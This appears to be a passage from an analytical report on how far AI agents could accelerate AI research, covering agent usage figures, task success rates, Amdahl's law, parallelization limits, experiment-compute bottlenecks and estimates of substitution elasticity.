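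By October the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Calendar days include weekends, so the figure to compare with the earlier 3.1 is about 8 agent-workdays per human workday, assuming a five-day week. If OpenAI counted agents and researchers the same way both times, use more than doubled in about two months.

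The October figure also suggests that OpenAI's agents are idle for much of the day. It works out to an average of 1.9 agents per researcher running at any moment, but two-thirds of researchers had four or more running at their daily peak.

OpenAI has also moved computing power to this work. The GPT-5.6 announcement in July reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running models that write code for its own staff) had grown 100-fold in six months. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started below 1% and can't grow a hundredfold again. Agents' token use inside the company grew only about 22-fold over the same period. The two measures may cover different groups of staff, and larger models need more computing power per token. OpenAI cautions that neither figure measures research progress.

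Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If they ran continuously, their hours would equal those of 126,000 full-time jobs. That fits Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, which predicted that each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow within a year or two from a few thousand people to tens of thousands, mostly agents, and then to hundreds of thousands.

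It is hard to tell how busy those 30,000 agents are. Anthropic passes their actions through an automatic monitor, and Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the monitor analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August. If all of them came from this platform, each agent took about 45 checked actions an hour, or one every 80 seconds. A busy programmer might issue commands at a similar rate. An agent may do a lot of thinking between actions, but this figure is not evidence of researchers working at 50 times human speed.

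Anthropic therefore has about a seventh as many agents as *AI 2027* has copies. The gap in speed is probably larger, and the agents are less able, since the copies in the scenario match the best human researchers. Many of today's agents do quite simple work, such as watching a training run and reporting problems, which can take many agent-hours without much thought.

### Hours that produce nothing

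An agent's running time is useful only if the work succeeds, and long tasks fail more often. METR's tests show this, and Anthropic's Economic Index report found the same in everyday use of Claude. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 gives figures for research tasks. In October, agents succeeded without help on an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March.

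If errors occurred at a constant rate, a 46% success rate on three-hour tasks would imply 21% on six-hour tasks. The actual success rate on six-hour tasks is higher. Agents may notice and repair some of their mistakes, or researchers may delegate long tasks only when they look suitable. OpenAI warns that changes in what its staff delegate could also explain part of the improvement since March.

Success depends at least as much on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

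If a failed attempt produces nothing useful and every task is two to eight hours long, only 2 to 2.6 of the 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher lead to a result. This estimate is crude, because a failed attempt can still leave usable code and a successful one may have taken some of a person's time. OpenAI's September report found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. Infobae reports that OpenAI researchers also complained of "AI slop", poor work that somebody has to review closely before building on it.

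Because machine labour is cheap, a failed task can be tried again. If each attempt has a 46% chance of success and a computer can recognise a correct result, at least one of three independent attempts will succeed 84% of the time. But attempts by copies of the same model are not independent. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of METR's tasks near its time horizon, and more attempts at those would only have cost more.

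In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, too, four agents working on a task in parallel did better than one but did not come close to doing four times as much. In this setting, called ultra, they scored 91.9% on a benchmark of command-line work, compared with 88.8% for one agent, and 74.3% on a set of security problems, compared with 71.2%. They also reached good results sooner.

When no computer can check the result, a person has to, and that limits how many agents a researcher can use. Suppose it takes half an hour to set a three-hour task and check the result. A researcher who does nothing else can handle 16 attempts in an eight-hour day. At a 46% success rate, about seven would succeed, producing about 22 hours of useful work. A hundred more agents would not raise that total, because nobody would have time to check their results. Raising the success rate to 90% would almost double it.

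## Research steps that cannot be hurried or divided

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. For 80 of them someone is thinking, writing code or reading results, and for the other 20 everyone is waiting for experiments to finish. A machine that works 50 times as fast as a person does the 80 days of work in 1.6 days. The experiments still take 20 days, so the project takes 21.6 days, which is about 4.6 times as fast. Even a machine that thought infinitely fast would need the 20 days, so it could make the project at most five times as fast.

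### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists call this calculation Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the project's time that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). The table gives the result for a machine that works at human speed but never stops (s = 4.2), one that works 50 times as fast, and one with no limit on its speed.

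| Share of time that gets faster (p) | s = 4.2 | s = 50 | Unlimited s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 3.6 | 14.5 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 4.1 | 33.6 | 100 |

Once s is 50, increasing it further hardly helps unless p is close to 1. With p at 0.8, infinite speed would raise the overall speed-up only from 4.6 to 5, whereas raising p to 0.95 and keeping s at 50 would triple it. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies the formula to science in general. In its example, doing 40% of the work 90 times as fast gets the whole job done only 65.5% faster.

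The column for continuous work can overstate the gain, because experiments already run overnight. A researcher who works from nine to five can start a 16-hour training run at the end of the day and read the result at nine the next morning. A machine that works at the same speed without breaks also needs eight hours of work and 16 hours of waiting, so it is no faster. At 50 times human speed, the work takes about ten minutes, but the whole cycle still takes more than 16 hours, so the machine is only about 1.5 times as fast as the person.

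Amdahl's law treats p as fixed, which is one reason Duraisamy calls his own analysis simplistic. A fast researcher could start a second project while waiting for results, which raises total output but doesn't finish the first project any sooner. It could also shorten the wait by thinking longer about which experiments to run or by stopping a hopeless run early. Many AI agents don't yet do any of this. *AIRA2*, a 2026 paper from Meta by Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, reports that an agent that waits for each result can test only about 1 to 20 candidate solutions a day when the experiments are large.

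A similar ceiling applies if machines can do only some of the tasks in research and people must do the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the most that such a mixed workforce could achieve with unlimited computing power:

maximum research capacity = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is the capacity of the people alone, and α is the share of tasks that machines can do. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how well extra work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. When σ is 0, extra work doesn't make up for the lack at all, and the formula gives Amdahl's ceiling. If machines do 80% of the tasks, the ceiling is five times L when σ is 0 and 25 times L when σ is 0.5.

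This ceiling rises as machines take over more tasks. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if automation advances fast enough. But a three-day training run takes three days whether a person or a machine starts it, so automating every task wouldn't remove the wait for experiments.

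### Adding more researchers

A company could also run more copies of its AI researchers. How much this speeds up a project depends on how much of the work the copies can do in parallel.

Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, studied problems that have many possible approaches, each with a low chance of success. Suppose each approach takes a month to test and has a 10% chance of working. The average time to find one that works is then:

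| Researchers | Average time | Average number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 months | 10 |
| 10 | 1.5 months | 15 |
| 100 | 1 month | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 1,000 |

Ten researchers are only 6.5 times as fast as one, even though they never get in each other's way, because some of them are still testing ideas in the month when a colleague succeeds. Adding researchers beyond a hundred saves almost no time. A single researcher who could complete each test ten times as fast would need one month, the same as a hundred researchers, but would run only ten tests.

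Economists often describe such losses with an exponent, λ:

research output ∝ (number of researchers)^λ

If the exponent λ is 1, output grows in proportion to the number of researchers. If λ is 0.7, 50 times as many researchers produce 15.5 times as much, and if it is 0.3, they produce only 3.2 times as much. A commenter on Greenblatt and Lifland's 2025 post on slow corporations said 0.4 was about the harshest value they had heard of, possibly from studies of software engineering. At that value, 50 times as many researchers would produce about five times as much.

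No single exponent fits the table above, where going from one researcher to ten corresponds to a λ of about 0.8 and going from 100 to 1,000 corresponds to a λ of zero. A constant exponent also implies that a large enough workforce could make progress arbitrarily fast. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill object in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments have to finish and some discoveries have to come before others.

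### Trammell's model

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) presents a model in which research cannot be fully parallelized. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, starts from a difference between making goods and making discoveries. Twice as many workers, machines and buildings can make at least twice as many goods, because the second set can do whatever the first does. But two research teams that do the same work make the same discovery, and the second copy of it is nearly worthless.

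Trammell gives the example of a robot factory whose engineers want to make robots more cheaply. However many engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", meaning anything that helps researchers divide work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. He also includes Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents.

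At any moment, the technology available puts a ceiling on how much research effort a project can use. Effort above the ceiling adds nothing. In AI research, Trammell sees two main causes:

- **Serial depth.** A training run consists partly of calculations that need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but shortening each run takes better technology, such as faster chips.
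- **Coordination.** A million AI researchers are useful only if they can make different plans, learn from one another's results and combine what they find.

Researchers also can't get around this limit by trying every possible model at once. A model with 10 trillion internal numbers, each either 0 or 1, would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

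If machines do all AI research and their numbers grow very quickly, the outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens to progress |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | The same as in models without a ceiling |
| More slowly than research effort, but faster than the technology the research is improving | It still explodes, but takes longer |
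| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | It may settle at a faster rate without accelerating indefinitely |

Trammell thinks that parallelization technology usually kept up in the past, so a shortage of researchers was the more important limit. If so, we can learn little from historical growth rates about where the ceiling is or how fast it can rise. This weakens forecasts that extrapolate from those rates, but it isn't evidence that the ceiling is low.

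Trammell also expects that machines may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything that existing ones know, and they can share code and experiment records without years of training. That could raise the ceiling a lot, but perhaps only once. Copies of one model tend to have the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied.

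### What happens when agents work in parallel

Trammell proposed an experiment to find the limit on how much adding agents speeds up research. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group made in a fixed time. They could then see at what group size agents began to duplicate work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools raised that size.

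In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (November 2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues gave up to 100 agents, all running a fairly small model, 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, including writing faster code for chips and formalising a mathematical proof. A computer scored every attempt, and only the best one counted. When the agents worked independently, 50 of them achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that 100 achieved.

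Part of the reason is statistical. If scores follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is

μ + σ · a_N

where a_N is 1.5 for 10 attempts, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of agents adds less than the one before.

When the researchers let agents share notes on a forum, a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64 on all four tasks where very large teams were tried. Ten separate teams of ten did better, scoring 27% higher on average than 100 independent agents. Reorganising the same number of agents therefore improved their results, as Trammell's idea of parallelization technology would suggest.

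Meta's experiments also show how much sharing matters. Hambardzumyan and colleagues entered agents in 30 past data-science competitions and ranked them against the human entrants. Eight agents that built on each other's solutions reached the 60th percentile in three hours. A single agent reached the 57th in 24 hours, using the same total chip time, so in this case eight agents did about as well as one agent working eight times as long. Eight agents that shared nothing reached only the 65th percentile after 72 hours, compared with the 64th for one agent. The returns to adding agents also fell quickly, since four agents that shared their work did about as well as eight after 24 hours.

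Results on training small language models, the kind of task Trammell suggested, are mixed. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that four parallel agents helped on three of four tasks, but not on improving the training of a small model. *AutoScientists* (2026) reports progress on similar work after its agents divided into three teams, which worked on the model's structure, its training schedule and the method of adjusting its parameters. Agents can also handle parallel work badly. In one trial in *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent launched three training runs at once, got no readable output from them, and scored zero.

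All of these groups are much smaller than the 200,000 copies in *AI 2027*, and most of the tasks are scored automatically. The experiments in *AutoScientists* take five minutes each, so they provide some evidence about coordination but almost none about the delay from training runs that last weeks.

### The slow corporation

Greenblatt and Lifland approach the question from the other direction. They ask how much progress an AI company would lose if its researchers were slower, and use the answer to estimate how much it would gain if they were faster. They imagine three companies:

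| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Typical mix at a leading AI company | Equal to the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips × years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

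The three companies have different amounts of time, which represent different working speeds. SlowCorp's week represents a year of work by staff at a fiftieth of normal human speed, and AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent a year of work by staff at 50 times human speed. All three companies have the same total computing power.

Greenblatt, the post's main author, thinks NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If slower, fewer and weaker researchers reduce a company's progress that much, then faster, more numerous and better ones should increase it by a similar factor. That suggests AutomatedCorp would make algorithmic progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is about 20 times.

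The 20-fold speed-up is a cautious figure in some respects. With λ at 0.3, 50 times the staff would do 3.2 times the research work, and working 50 times as fast would raise that to 160 times, before any allowance for quality. But by Amdahl's law, a 20-fold speed-up is possible only if unavoidable waiting takes up no more than 5% of NormalCorp's time.

Amdahl's law also gives a reason to doubt the symmetry. Take the 100-day project again, with 80 days of work and 20 of waiting. Researchers 50 times slower need 4,000 days for the work, so the project takes 4,020 days, about 40 times as long. Researchers 50 times faster finish the project only 4.6 times as fast. Slowing researchers down can therefore change the pace of research much more than speeding them up by the same factor, even if nothing about the present is special.

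Greenblatt anticipates a version of this objection. He imagines aliens 50 times slower than people who wonder what researchers as fast as ours would do for them. They could use the same arguments to doubt that speed would help, and they would be wrong. So unless people know where they stand relative to the limits, they should expect the jump beyond human speed to bring gains similar to those from the jump from alien to human speed. But the aliens could check how they spend their time. In the example, they spend 0.5% of the project waiting for experiments, compared with 20% for people, so they have good reason to expect more from extra speed. Greenblatt accepts that detailed analysis or experiments could justify expecting different gains from the two jumps, although he doubts that anyone can do the analysis reliably. Measuring the share of time spent waiting seems a manageable first step,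 even if p would change as researchers adapted.

The post considers other differences between the jumps. Larger workforces lose more efficiency by working in parallel, so Greenblatt made SlowCorp's staff only 5 times smaller than NormalCorp's but AutomatedCorp's 50 times larger. This implies a λ of 0.7 for the smaller jump and 0.3 for the larger one, so both change output about threefold. People also find it hard to get anything done in a week, which makes SlowCorp look worse than a company of slow thinkers would be. A few excellent researchers may also matter more than a high average, in which case SlowCorp loses more by having none than AutomatedCorp gains by having 200,000.

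One commenter thought SlowCorp would do badly for a different reason. Nobody today would know how to use its 625,000 chips per researcher. A company that had always had slow staff and abundant chips would have developed other methods, such as automating far more of its experiments. The commenter thought such a company would still be slower than NormalCorp but couldn't guess by how much. If the commenter is right, the intuition that SlowCorp would achieve very little comes partly from assuming it would use today's methods, and the estimate for AutomatedCorp loses some of its support.

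AutomatedCorp has the opposite shortage, with one chip-year for each year of a researcher's own time, compared with 2,500 at NormalCorp. Greenblatt illustrates this worry with the example of growing wheat, where a hundredfold cut in water ruins the harvest but a hundredfold increase hardly helps. He doubts that it makes a big difference, because the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in 12 years without making either computing power or researchers' time useless. Commenters replied that the field had years to adapt, and that the experiments it needed grew as well.

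Another commenter accepted the overall argument but thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than a twentyfold one, because a thousand research groups might have the same 20 insights many times over. Because waiting for experiments skews the likely speed-up downward, twentyfold looks more like an optimistic case than a central estimate, unless AI researchers can make their experiments much shorter.

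### What speed offers that numbers do not

Running an AI researcher faster can shorten the time taken by a chain of steps that depend on one another, which running more copies can't do. A single fast researcher also doesn't have to brief colleagues or discard duplicated work, and it can use each result to choose its next step.

This matters in AI research because researchers often have enough ideas already. In an interview quoted in the discussion of Greenblatt and Lifland's post, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas says that people in the field have long lists of ideas to try, and that much of their effort goes into working out why an experiment failed and deciding which idea to pursue next on very imperfect information. More copies could add to these lists, while a faster researcher could shorten the time between experiments.

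Using fewer, faster copies of an AI model can increase research output even when it reduces the total amount of work. In Steinhardt's exchange, one copy that is k² times as fast replaces k³ copies. If research output is speed × copies^λ, the exchange multiplies output by k^(2 − 3λ), so output rises whenever λ is below two-thirds. With k = 5, the total amount of work falls to a fifth. Output rises nearly sixfold if λ = 0.3 and falls by 15% if λ = 0.7. The formula leaves out time spent waiting for experiments, which would reduce the advantage of speed.

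Extra speed is also wasted on an agent that can't use more time. On one machine-learning task, Wang and colleagues found that doubling an agent's session from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, while two agents working together for 6 hours gained 5.4 points. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, a team of agents that had stopped improving gained just 1.4% from 30 more proposals each. On another task, a team whose agents periodically discarded their past sessions finished 15% ahead of parallel agents that kept theirs. Agents like these would plateau sooner if they ran 50 times as fast, but they wouldn't do 50 years of research in a year.

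## Experiments and the computing power they use

Experiments take chips as well as time. A company can do independent training runs in parallel only if it has enough chips for all of them, so a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments it can run each year, however many researchers it has. *Experiment compute* is the computing power researchers use to test ideas, as distinct from the final training of a released model. Much of the disagreement about automated research is about how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiment compute.

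### What the laboratories use it for

To test a change that might help models learn more from the same amount of computing power, a researcher trains two small models, one with the change and one without, and compares them. If the change helps, the researcher repeats the comparison with larger models, because a gain on a small model can disappear on a large one. Changes that still help go into a trial of the whole training recipe, often called a derisking run. The company starts training the model it will release only after this trial. Researchers also use computing power to generate training data, find out why a run failed, and train models that are never released.

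Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went to the final training runs of released models. The rest is often described as spending on experiments, but it also includes generating data and training unreleased models.

The estimate involves some guesswork. OpenAI reported $3 billion for training, plus $1 billion for research that it had spread over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion. Without the doubling, final runs would still be only about 12% of the total. The largest final run, for GPT-4.5, used between 40,000 and 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. At the top of both ranges and at $3 per chip-hour, it would have cost about $1.2 billion, or a quarter of the $5 billion total. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that most of the money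 went to things other than final runs, provided the leaked spending figures are roughly right.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the calculation for two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models. The newsletter Interconnects used this work and figures for Olmo 3, a model from the research institute Ai2, to estimate the share for research and development at about 80%, with wide error bars.

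All these shares are measured in dollars. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, because jobs fail and researchers stop to look for bugs, so experiments probably make up a smaller share of the calculations.

Spending on research can also grow while final training runs shrink. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise to about $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

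Companies spend billions on experiments, which suggests that even clever people can't do without them. But the spending doesn't prove that experiments are the bottleneck, because if many of the runs are badly chosen, choosing better ones could save a lot of money.

### A formula with two inputs

Economists often use a constant-elasticity formula to describe how two inputs combine:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

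Here Y is the pace of progress in AI software, K is experiment compute, and L is the research labour of people and machines together. Each counts as 1 at today's level. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the importance of compute at the start. The number ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other:

- If ρ is 1, a laboratory can replace lost chips with extra researchers at a fixed rate, and could in principle do without chips.
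- If ρ is 0, it needs both, but more researchers always help. Each doubling of labour multiplies progress by the same amount.
- If ρ is below 0, progress has a ceiling when compute stays fixed. The further ρ is below 0, the lower the ceiling and the sooner extra researchers stop helping.

Tom Davidson works through the formula with equal weights (α = 0.5) in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Suppose ρ is −0.2, compute stays at 1, and labour rises to 100. Then 100^(−0.2) is 0.398, and

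Y = [0.5 + 0.5 × 0.398]^(−5) = 0.699^(−5) ≈ 6

A hundred times the labour makes progress six times as fast. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks toward zero and the speedup approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32. If ρ is −1, the maximum speedup is only 2.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
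| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

With ten times the labour, it makes little difference whether ρ is 0 or −0.4. With a thousand times the labour, progress is 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 but only 5 times as fast if ρ is −0.4. People who disagree about ρ can therefore agree about the first few years of automation and still expect very different amounts of progress later.

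The results also depend on the equal weights, which probably overstate labour's contribution. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, the weights can be inferred from its spending shares. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill guess that computing power takes 59% to 75% of research spending at AI companies. With α at two-thirds and ρ at −0.2, a hundred times the labour gives only 3 times the progress, and the ceiling drops from 32 to less than 8. Even with no ceiling (ρ = 0), a hundred times the labour gives 4.6 times the progress instead of 10.

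In ordinary research, by contrast, labour makes up about 70% of the cost, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), and an α of 0.3 would put the ceiling above 400.

Machine researchers also run on chips, which a laboratory may have to take from its experiments. If it gives up half its experiment compute to get the hundredfold increase in labour, progress in the equal-weight example with ρ at −0.2 is 3.6 times as fast instead of 6 times. But a laboratory's total compute need not stay fixed. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so they could buy or rent more.

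### Attempts to estimate ρ

Lacking a better estimate, researchers at Epoch AI borrowed one from manufacturing. Economists usually report the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of its two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The conversion to ρ is ρ = 1 − 1/σ. A 2014 study of American factories by Oberfield and Raval estimated σ for labour and capital at 0.7, so ρ is about −0.4 and the ceiling is just under 6. The Epoch AI researchers argued that complementarity this strong would make a software-only acceleration die out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson had heard of other economic estimates of ρ from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings from about 2 to 100.

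Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected figures on wages, staff numbers, and the price and amount of computing power used at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data cover 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024, with some companies covered for only part of that period.

In those years computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies respond to a 1% fall in its relative price by raising compute per employee by more than 1%, σ is above 1 and the two inputs are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6, so there would be no ceiling.

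They then tried a second version, in which the input that matters is the number of experiments near the size of the leading models. A company with enough research compute for one full-size run can do only one such experiment, unless it can learn the same thing from smaller ones. Training runs grew so fast that a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though chips got cheaper. Yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power, probably because they couldn't replace it with more work by researchers.

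This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments rises with them.

The same 27 observations therefore support opposite answers, depending on what counts as an experiment. The second version also rests on particularly weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of full-size experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" for that reason.

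The ratio also looks odd given Epoch AI's finding that final runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separated research from training. An error in the ratio would not matter if it were the same every year, but a ratio that changed over time would bias both estimates.

Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 paper, which calls their earlier findings "inconclusive" because of the quality of the data and uncertainty about whether larger training runs make researchers need more experiment compute. The second reason is the point on which the two versions differ.

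The success of companies with few chips could mean that good researchers can make up for missing experiments. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek, for example, stayed close behind OpenAI on at least some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. But a follower can also learn from the leader which ideas work, through publications, rumours or training on the leader's outputs. Interconnects describes the Chinese industry as built around learning quickly from peers to avoid paying for the same research twice. Somebody still had to run the original experiments, and a company with the best AI researchers in the world would have no leader to learn from.

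### Smaller and cheaper experiments

Davidson has several reasons to think ρ is closer to zero for AI research than for factories. One is that chips matter only because they run experiments, and experiments come to need less compute. If an improved method trains a model of the same ability with half the compute, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Both inputs then grow without any new hardware.

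A sceptic can answer that experiments on older models are of little use for building new ones. The company will also use the better method in its final training run, so it will have enough computing power for only the same number of full-size experiments as before.

Davidson replies that for ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-full-size experiments. If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is a good argument against the strictest version of the objection, in which only full-size experiments count.

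It is weaker against milder versions, because total computing power grew enormously over the same period. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cautions that past estimates may credit software with gains that were possible only with larger computers. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing power but fairly small gains when it uses little.

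Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that algorithmic efficiency in the first stage of training, on general text, grew by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. Over five years, that is a 98-fold gain for large models and less than an eightfold gain for small ones, so a laboratory that tested only small models would have seen very little of the improvement. The gap may be partly due to developers' choices, though, because they expected to have more chips every year and had good reason to look for methods that work at large scale. With a fixed stock of chips, they might have found more methods suited to that stock.

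Davidson also doubts that anyone should extrapolate the formula so far. In the data behind the economic estimates, the ratio of labour to capital often varies only about twofold, whereas automation could raise it by many powers of ten. Those estimates also measure what happens when a factory hires more workers, but not what happens when workers become smarter or faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee.

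Estimates of ρ tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. He also suggests that fast AI researchers could make that change in days or weeks. But reorganising research would itself take experiments to find out which new methods work.

Some ways to improve AI may also need few experiments. For example, developers can build better software around a finished model or train it a little further on a specific task. Davidson points out that the objection fails if even one such route works without running short of computing power.

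Finally, he finds any ceiling below 10 times today's pace implausible, because an unlimited supply of perfect researchers could stop hopeless runs early, remove waste from every program and think of much better ideas. At ρ = −0.4, they could not make progress even six times as fast as today. His objection is an intuition, and he concedes that a sceptic could simply accept a low ceiling.

His best guess is that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. In that range, limited compute would hardly slow the early stages of automation but could matter a great deal later. He gives a 10–40% chance that better software alone could match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year, and says further research could change his mind.

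### What AI researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company replaced each employee with 30 digital copies, each as skilled as the original and able to think 30 times as fast, which would multiply the company's labour by 900. Computing power for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate, and the company would have extra chips to run the copies.

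The five researchers thought progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, and stressed how unsure they were. In the formula with equal weights, a twofold speed-up from 900 times the labour corresponds to a ρ of about −1, and a twentyfold one to about −0.07. Their estimates span nearly the whole range of ρ that the economists and Davidson disagree about. The sample was small and drawn from the interviewers' professional contacts, who probably expected faster progress than most of the field.

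Most of the researchers named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said the company already had a backlog of jobs waiting for chips, so more people with ideas would not help much. For small experiments, writing the code often costs more than running it. Machine researchers could write that code quickly and so run many more small experiments, but several small experiments can't always replace a large one. For example, one researcher said that training a model on people's ratings of its answers works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

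The researchers disagreed most about how much a laboratory could gain by choosing its experiments better. One thought people were already good at this and that noisy results limit how good anyone can be. Another thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so researchers with more time to think might pick more of the valuable ones. Some experiments also address questions that turn out to be misguided, and one researcher thought avoiding all such mistakes would save a lot.

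AI agents don't yet choose well how to use computing power for experiments. *MLS-Bench* (2026) tested five of them on improving the training of language models. In the standard version, each agent could make three full training runs of a fairly small model. In the other version, it could divide the computing power for the first two runs as it liked, for example among many smaller experiments. The agents often did worse in this second version. Agents that can't allocate a small amount of computing power sensibly won't relieve a shortage of chips, though the models tested were from early 2026 and this could change quickly.

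### Trials that could measure the limit

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers should run experiments on research itself, because more theory and more statistics on old data will not settle the matter. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each discovers. Random assignment matters because the best teams in real companies may get the most chips, which makes chips look more useful than they are. They also propose testing systematically whether methods that work in small training runs work in large ones. They admit that the largest tests would need as much computing power as a leading model, which few organisations have.

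Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to randomise how much labour and how much experiment compute teams receive. Because this is expensive, they suggest using AI agents in place of people. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers in a survey how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

The survey would provide some information about the weights, but it could hardly measure ρ. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 41% faster if ρ is 0, 40% faster if it is −0.2, and still 33% faster if it is −1. No manager could distinguish the first two. With a hundred times as many researchers, progress would be 10, 6 and 2 times as fast for the same three values, and a trial could detect those differences. Nobody can hire that many people for an experiment, so AI agents are the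 only practical choice, and the result would then depend on how good the agents are.

No company appears to have published a randomised trial of this kind, but some of the tools now exist. *RSIGym* (2026) gives an agent a fixed budget for generating data, training models and testing them, and stops all work when the budget runs out. Its designers can change the budget and keep everything else the same. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments. The system being tested has 40 hours on a single chip, and a separate agent does all the coding, so poor programming is less likely to hide good judgement.

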